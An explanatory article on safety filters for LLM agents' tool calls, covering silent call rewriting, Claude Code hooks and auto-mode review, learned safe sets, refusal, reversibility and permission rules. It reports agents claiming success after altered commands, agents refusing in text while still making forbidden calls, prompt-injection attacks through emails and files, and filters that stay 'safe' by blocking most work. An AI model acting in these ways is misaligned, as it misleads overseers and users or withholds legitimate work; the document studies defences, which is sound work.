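When a filter sends advice, the agent writes the corrected call itself, which doesn't always work better than a simple check. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their company's filter on 400 scenarios with four models. The agents made unsafe calls in 10.6 per cent of runs without a filter and in 7.7 per cent when the filter checked each call. Letting the agents revise their plans lowered this to 7.1 per cent, but the further drop could easily be chance. Task completion stayed at about 70 per cent throughout.

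Their tests on text answers better compare corrections written by a separate model with those written by the original model. They took 426 answers that had failed the filter's standards, such as those for reliability and privacy. A separate safety-trained model rewrote the answers, or the original model repaired them using the filter's feedback. The separate model brought 97 per cent of the answers up to standard, compared with 60 per cent for self-repair. But its rewriting cut their average usefulness, as rated by another language model, by 22 per cent, while self-repair did not reduce it. The self-repaired answers also stayed closer to the originals in embedding distance. This fits the idea that a filter loses information about the goal when it writes the correction itself, though these tests used prose answers rather than tool calls such as bookings.

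### When the agent doesn't know

Suppose the filter changes the employee's fare from business to economy and runs the call without telling the agent. The agent's history now contains a business-class booking followed by a confirmation. The agent may tell the employee to use the business lounge. If it later sees "economy" on the ticket, it may conclude that the airline made a mistake, cancel, and book again. The filter changed only one field, but the agent is now planning around a call that never ran. A learning algorithm has the same problem when it records the proposed action with the result of the executed one.

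In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) define *intent-execution correspondence* as a match between the action the agent's call denotes and the action the computer carries out. They looked for mismatches caused by the several layers of software that carry a call from the agent to the program, not by safety filters. Any of these layers can drop a quotation mark or cut off a long command.

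Yang and colleagues drew their main data from 47,828 shell calls that coding agents made for six developers on Windows. The tool that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to run Bash commands changed 12.0 per cent of the 7,491 calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. About 2.5 per cent of all the calls changed. On Linux, neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changed any commands, but four other agent systems did. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to how each system launches its commands rather than to the operating system.

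Changes to backslashes affected 663 calls, 535 of which ran the wrong action without reporting an error. Other changes caused errors, but the messages were misleading because they pointed to the agent's own text. In 306 of the 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parse error, the agent's text was valid until the software damaged it. Retrying recovered only 162 of these.

In one experiment, 13 models had to save a change to a program with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, which the software then altered. Only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message, and 19 ended with the agent claiming success. A filter's rewrite should do less damage, because it produces a valid call that somebody deliberately chose. These rates therefore don't apply to safety filters, but the mechanism does, because the agent again has a false record of what ran.

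Yang and colleagues repair the path by sending each call in a form that the faulty layer can't alter. If no such form exists, their software rejects the call and reports what it did not execute and why. By the same standard, a safety filter should block a call it would otherwise replace and suggest the replacement, as MENTOR does. A filter that has to rewrite calls itself could at least add a line to the result, such as "booked in economy, because the manual requires an urgent reason for business class".

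### What current products allow

Developers can already build filters that rewrite calls silently. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code describes *hooks*, programs that run at set points in the agent's work. A hook that runs before a tool call can change the call's input. It can also allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or in some settings defer it until an answer arrives. If several hooks disagree, denial takes precedence, followed by deferral, asking, and allowing.

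Applications built on the same agent can pass a call to a person, who may change it before approving it. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* states that Claude then "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything". The guide recommends such changes for cleaning up arguments or limiting access. It also describes rejecting the call with a reason, or blocking it and suggesting an alternative, and Claude sees the message in both cases. Qoder, another agent product, also lets an application approve a call by returning "the original or reviewed tool input", according to Qoder's *Approval and User Input*.

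A Claude Code hook can add a note to the agent's context, so the hook's developer can tell the agent that its tool call was changed. Anthropic advises writing such notes as statements of fact, because text that reads like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection. Claude may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as context. A filter's advice should therefore say that the manual restricts business class, without telling the agent to rebook.

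In Claude Code's auto mode, a server reviews tool calls in place of the user. It reviews the input that Claude wrote, not the version a hook returned, so Claude Code may deny a call that a hook has changed. Claude can then issue the changed call itself. If it repeats the changed input exactly, the hook can still block the call but can no longer edit it, so the call that runs is one that Claude wrote and the server reviewed. In some sessions, though, certain hooks can still change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial.

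## Which assumptions of control-theoretic filters hold for tool calls

A hook can block or change a command before it runs, but this alone doesn't guarantee safety. The proof that a car with a safety filter never hits a wall depends on knowing the car's position and speed, predicting its response to the brakes, and computing which states still leave room to stop. The filter also needs a braking manoeuvre that always works and enough time to find a safe action. Tool calls meet each of these conditions only in some settings.

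| Condition | A setting where it holds | A setting where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The filter can observe the state | A budget cap, where the state is the total spent so far | An email already sent, which the recipient may or may not have read |
| The filter can predict what a call does | A file sandbox, where deleting a file removes only that file | A web service with undocumented effects |
| Someone can compute the safe set | A budget cap, where the total must stay within the limit | A ban on sending anything confidential |
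| A safe fallback always exists | A file sandbox with snapshots of the old files | An email that has already leaked a password |
| The filter can search the safe actions in time | A menu of six tools | The wording of an email, which has endless safe versions |

The actions of a single agent often fall on both sides of this table. For example, an agent may draft a report in a sandbox, where the filter can undo any change, and then email it to a customer, which is irreversible.

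### Describing the state in a few facts

An agent's transcript grows with every call and soon becomes too long to serve as the state. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates...* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) replaces the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In its simulated file system, these are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has issued a destructive call.

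The filter's facts must be sufficient, meaning that nothing else in the transcript would help predict the next state once the filter has those facts and the next call. Baheri and Wei checked this by testing whether the results of a call also depended on the state before the current one. With the full list of facts, they found no dependence in the 15 cases with enough data. When they left out the fact about confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7. The test can reveal that facts are missing, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is sufficient.

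Enforcing some rules takes very little state. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, imagines an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules. It may not exceed a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal information to unapproved recipients. A program can enforce the limit and the revocation exactly, with a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock. The rule about personal information requires a judgement about meaning, which a program can make only with some error.

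Ray measured the effects of such errors using 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. A judge based on Gemma 2, tuned to miss at most 10 per cent of violations, blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. To miss at most 5 per cent, all 23 judges had to block everything. The small sample explains much of this, because the tuning method needs at least 19 known violations to support a 5 per cent limit, and each half of the data had only 17 or 18. More examples would allow a less cautious threshold, but the designer would still have to trade missed violations against false alarms.

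### Predicting what a call will do

Baheri and Wei's filter requires a complete list of the possible results of a call, but the engineer doesn't need to know in advance how likely each one is. Extra entries only make the filter more cautious, but the guarantee no longer holds if a possible result is missing. For example, if a booking site sometimes also enrols the customer in a paid membership and the engineer doesn't know this, the filter's calculation won't include it.

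Several recent filters use a language model to predict the results instead. *SafeMCP* (2026) predicts the state that a call will produce, then removes the agent's access to any tool that would cause irreversible harm from that state. This is action masking with a learned model of the dynamics. *SafePred* (2026) reports clear safety gains for a computer-using agent when a strong commercial model made the predictions, but open models without special training often flagged reasonable exploration as dangerous.

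Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this approach on newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In the strictest version, a model predicted the consequences of each action, and the agent had to revise any action flagged as too risky. On digital office tasks, this raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used 6.3 times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, three of the four agents completed fewer tasks with confirmed safety than without predictions.

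Several models identified far fewer risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next step, which is the kind of prediction a safe set most depends on. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most actions were harmless.

Better information about a single step didn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a sandbox and gave one agent the actual result. Its safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 with ordinary predictions, and it completed slightly less of its work. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. So at least some of the safety gain came from interrupting the agent rather than from the content of the predictions.

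### Computing a safe set from logs

With a few facts as the state and a short menu of tools, Baheri and Wei can calculate the risk of every permitted sequence of calls. They start by counting how often each call led to each result in logs of earlier runs. The true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, so the filter allows for a total difference of up to

β = √( (2/n) ln( (2ᵏ − 2)R/δ ) ).

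Here n is the number of logged tries the filter uses, k is the number of possible results, R is the number of state-call pairs with uncertain results, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one bound is wrong.

Suppose a call has one harmless and one harmful result, and has done no harm in 4,000 tries. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.064. The probability of the harmful result can be as high as half of β, so the filter treats the risk of harm as 3.2 per cent. If nobody has tried the call in that state, the filter treats the risk as 100 per cent.

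It then works backwards from the end of the task. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left (k now counts steps), the risk in any other state is

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls of the largest expected Vₖ₋₁(s′) that the bounds allow.

The program forbids calls one at a time until the risk from the starting state is below a chosen limit. The calculation assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted call, so the result holds for any agent, and a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

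The sandbox logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never caused harm. A filter that relied only on the logged frequencies certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade only 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call, and the adversary caused no harm. Seven agents, six of them based on small open language models, then completed 1,050 runs with the filter and no unsafe outcomes. Without it, the worst of them ended 85 per cent of its runs in an unsafe state.

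That sandbox is an easy case. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and random outcomes make the filter more restrictive. On a test grid where moves sometimes slipped sideways, the same method forbade about half of all moves.

### ReGuard: learning safety from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues avoid hand-picked facts by training a language model to estimate the safe set from text. Their filter, ReGuard, uses a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. During training, a simulator supplies a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative after a failure. The model learns a value Q for each action from

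Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min( ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) ),

where z is the text that describes the situation, s′ is the next state of the world, and γ is 0.99. Apart from the discounting, Q is the smallest margin that will occur if the best possible actions follow. It can therefore be negative well before anything goes wrong, like the value in a reachability filter.

At runtime, the filter's only input is the text. If the agent's action has a positive Q, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it switches to its own fallback, which picks the action with the highest Q rather than searching for the safe action nearest to the proposal.

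In the driving test, a car moved at constant speed along a road three metres wide with two round obstacles. At each step, the model read a description of the scene and chose left, straight on or right. The table shows how well each system drove on its own. Some actions put the car in a position from which the system's own fallback could not have recovered, and "Unsafe actions caught" is the share of these that the system recognised as unsafe.

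| System | Reached the goal | Failed | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Model trained on that filter's labels | 81.9% | 16.2% | not measured | not measured |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% | 56% | 99% |
| Model trained on a language model's ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% | not measured | not measured |
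| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% | 92% | 2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of a filter that had the car's exact position. Training on real outcomes worked far better than training on another model's assessment of each action. GPT-5 caught more unsafe actions, but only because it rejected almost everything. GPT-5 was also limited to minimal thinking, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would drive.

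ReGuard's weakness is that it overestimates its fallback. It allowed 44 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed. Each of these errors breaks the inductive argument for safety, which requires the fallback to work after every allowed action. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

The shopping test gave the agent a cart over its $50 budget and a fixed number of steps before checkout. Suppose two steps remain, each allows one removal, and the cart holds items at $40, $30, $20, $15 and $8. The total is $113, but the cart is still in the safe set because removing the two most expensive items leaves $43. Removing the $8 item first would be unsafe, since even removing the $40 item next would leave $65. The only safe actions are to remove the $40 item or the $30 one.

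ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, each got under budget from seven of eight starting carts. Three small Llama models did so from four or five. The test shows that a small model can learn a safe set from text. It doesn't show that a shop needs such a model, because this task meets every condition in the opening table, and a few lines of ordinary code that remove the most expensive items would do at least as well.

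In the third setting, the filter gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. The success rate rose from 45 to 64 per cent with an ordinary driver, and from 26 to 42 per cent with one who listened only to urgent advice. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction, so the experiment tested whether the filter could persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right direction. The filter intervened at 62 and 72 per cent of steps, respectively. These rates are high for a filter meant to intervene minimally, though the drivers were poor.

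Pandya and colleagues blended the learned safety values with the original model's token scores to keep the advice readable. For each token, such a blend gives the best balance between safety value and KL divergence from the original model. This keeps the advice close to the model's usual wording, but not necessarily to what the driver proposed.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and few developers have one for email or banking. Its safety rule is also fixed during training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* addresses the second limitation for robots by training one filter that takes its constraint from a written instruction.

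### When refusing is safe

Refusing a tool call seems like the smallest correction because it adds no new effects, and it is enough to enforce many rules. Ray shows that if a rule only forbids things and the agent hasn't broken it yet, blocking a call can never break it. For example, blocking a payment cannot push spending over a cap, and blocking an email cannot leak a password.

But the world may change while the agent does nothing. In the shopping example, refusing the removal of the $8 item uses one of the two remaining steps. The lowest possible total is then $73, so refusal is as unsafe as the call it blocks. Similarly, if the filter blocks a call to cancel a subscription that renews tomorrow, the renewal can break a budget cap.

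Refusal can also leave a job half done. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. Once the payment has gone through, a filter that can only allow or block calls cannot produce the confirmation. Blocking the payment instead would also stop runs in which the confirmation was about to follow. Similarly, if an agent has switched off a company's backups to move them to a new server, the least harmful option is to let it finish.

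Stopping a run can make a filter look better than it is. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that they had trained on the driving task. When the classifier detected danger, it ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The classifier had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, because a run that ends early cannot end in a crash, but its success rate was no higher than that of the unfiltered agents.

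The classifier also detected danger too late because it had learned only whether the next action would cause a crash, not whether a crash would become unavoidable. Even with a fallback that drove well on its own, success hardly improved. ReGuard did better with all three agents it guarded because its monitor and fallback learned together, so it usually intervened while the fallback could still help.

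A filter for tool calls can also score well on safety while stopping the agent from completing its tasks. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions that their filter relied on, the agent's safety score rose to 90.1, the highest of any version they tested with that agent, while its task completion score fell to 13.7. Baheri and Wei point out that a "safe and useless" filter, which permits only handing over to a human, always meets their risk limit.

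Ray's tests on a live agent show a less extreme case. A strict filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25 to 18 per cent. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a separate comparison of 389 pairs of runs, the filter prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it.

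What happens after a refusal strongly affects whether an agent completes its task. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked a forbidden call and let the agent try again, handing over to a human only after four refusals in a row. One small model tended to change file permissions before asking for confirmation. With the filter, it went back to ask for confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3 to 39 per cent. That rise would have been impossible if the first refusal had ended the run. Another model always started with the forbidden call, never succeeded and always stopped safely.

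The defence in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) also returns an explanation tailored to the violation. With this defence, the agent completed more tasks than it did with none, and no attack succeeded. Together with the results of MENTOR and TRIAD, this is good evidence that a filter should help the agent correct a refused call rather than only refuse it.

The filter has to block forbidden tool calls, because an agent can decline a request in its text and still make the call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found 219 cases of this, even though the agents' instructions stressed safety. Blocking forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data but did not make the six models attempt such calls less often.

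### Creating a way back

If a filter can undo a call completely, the call can't take the system out of the safe set. *POLAR* (2026) cites the classical definition from planning research, in which an action is reversible if later actions can restore the original state. A snapshot of a folder makes many file operations reversible in this sense, so it enlarges the safe set without changing the rules.

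Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls into five classes:

- R0 calls change nothing.
- R1 calls allow exact restoration.
- R2 calls allow compensation at a known, limited cost, such as a refund with a small fee.
- R3 calls are hard to recover from, for instance because another person has to help.
- R4 calls are irreversible.

R1 requires that someone recorded the old state, that the agent has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the agent can delete its own copy.

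Of the 536 tools in their register, 62 per cent are in R0 and 21 per cent in R4. These labels are drafts. One of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, and only half of the ratings matched. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an effect, for example whether an automatic notification makes a change visible to outsiders.

Restoring the old state can do damage even within a sandbox. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the snapshot removed both changes. A program that compared the three versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's, but when both had changed the same line, a person had to decide. The snapshot matches the original file exactly, but restoring it is too large a correction because it also removes work people wanted to keep.

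Whether a call is reversible also depends on the software around it. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A filter that has only the tool's name, "close tab", cannot determine whether the call is safe.

Delay is the remaining option for actions that reach other people. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the task as a whole. An email in the outbox can still be cancelled, but holding it works only if the agent can continue without a reply. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, since no snapshot covers them.

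Restoring files to an earlier state doesn't reset the information the agent has accumulated. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats that information and the state of the world as separate things that roll back differently. A filter that undoes an edit therefore has to notify the agent, just as a filter that rewrites a call should.

### Simple permission rules

A permission rule allows a call, denies it or asks a person. It needs no measure of distance between actions and no prediction of the future, and the people responsible for an agent can read it. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a filter built from such rules for agents that run on a developer's own computer. The rules allow reading files in the project folder, deny access to passwords and keys, and ask before running commands with administrator rights. In a test of 14 calls, the filter made the expected decision in 13, taking 0.2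 milliseconds on average.

The filter made one mistake in fourteen calls, and it was the kind rules are often criticized for. It denied the command `rm -rf /tmp/test`, which deletes a temporary folder, because the text starts with `rm -rf /`, which would delete the whole disk. It should have asked the user instead. Fourteen calls are too few to show how often this would happen in practice.

Rules can also limit which tools an agent can call. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) gives an agent only the tools its task is likely to need. An agent that summarises documents gets 4 tools instead of 15 and cannot run programs. The fixed rules take about 0.1 milliseconds per call, while a language model that checks the remaining calls takes about 800 milliseconds. In a test of 500 tasks, that model wrongly blocked about 22 harmless file operations, so the fixed rules did not cause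 all the lost work.

On a standard set of injection tests, the whole system lowered ordinary task completion only from 90.7 to 89.7 per cent, but it barely reduced the attack success rate, from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent. The attackers' instructions arrived in emails and files, and the agent could carry them out with tools it was allowed to use. A rule that lets the agent send email also lets it send email for an attacker, unless the rule restricts the recipient.

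Stricter rules would stop more of these attacks but require more approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied several policies to recorded agent runs. A policy that required approval before every change would have interrupted the 1,209 harmless runs 1,895 times. Only 118 of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without an approval request. The policy also missed 11 of the 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action. Their own filter caught all 29 with nine more interruptions than the approval policy, because it treated web visits after an agent had read data as possible leaks. Snapshots would have avoided just one interruption in the harmless runs, since they covered only additions to files.

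Ray proves that if rules can increase, decrease and test for zero two counters, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Spending caps and revoked permissions avoid this problem because their counters only go up.

Permission rules are therefore better when the tool's name and arguments are enough to identify the harm, as with a spending limit or a protected folder. Predictive filters are worth using mainly when the harm depends on what happens several steps later, though they are currently worst at long-range prediction. An engineer can combine the two by letting reversible calls run after a snapshot, applying fixed rules to irreversible ones, and using a slower model or a person for calls that the rules don't resolve.

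*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys designs for physical machines in which a language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast controller with proven properties keeps the machine stable. A car needs the fast controller because it keeps moving while the language model computes its output. Most tool calls can wait 800 milliseconds for a check, so an agent's filter usually has time to search for a safe action, though it may not be able to recognise one reliably.
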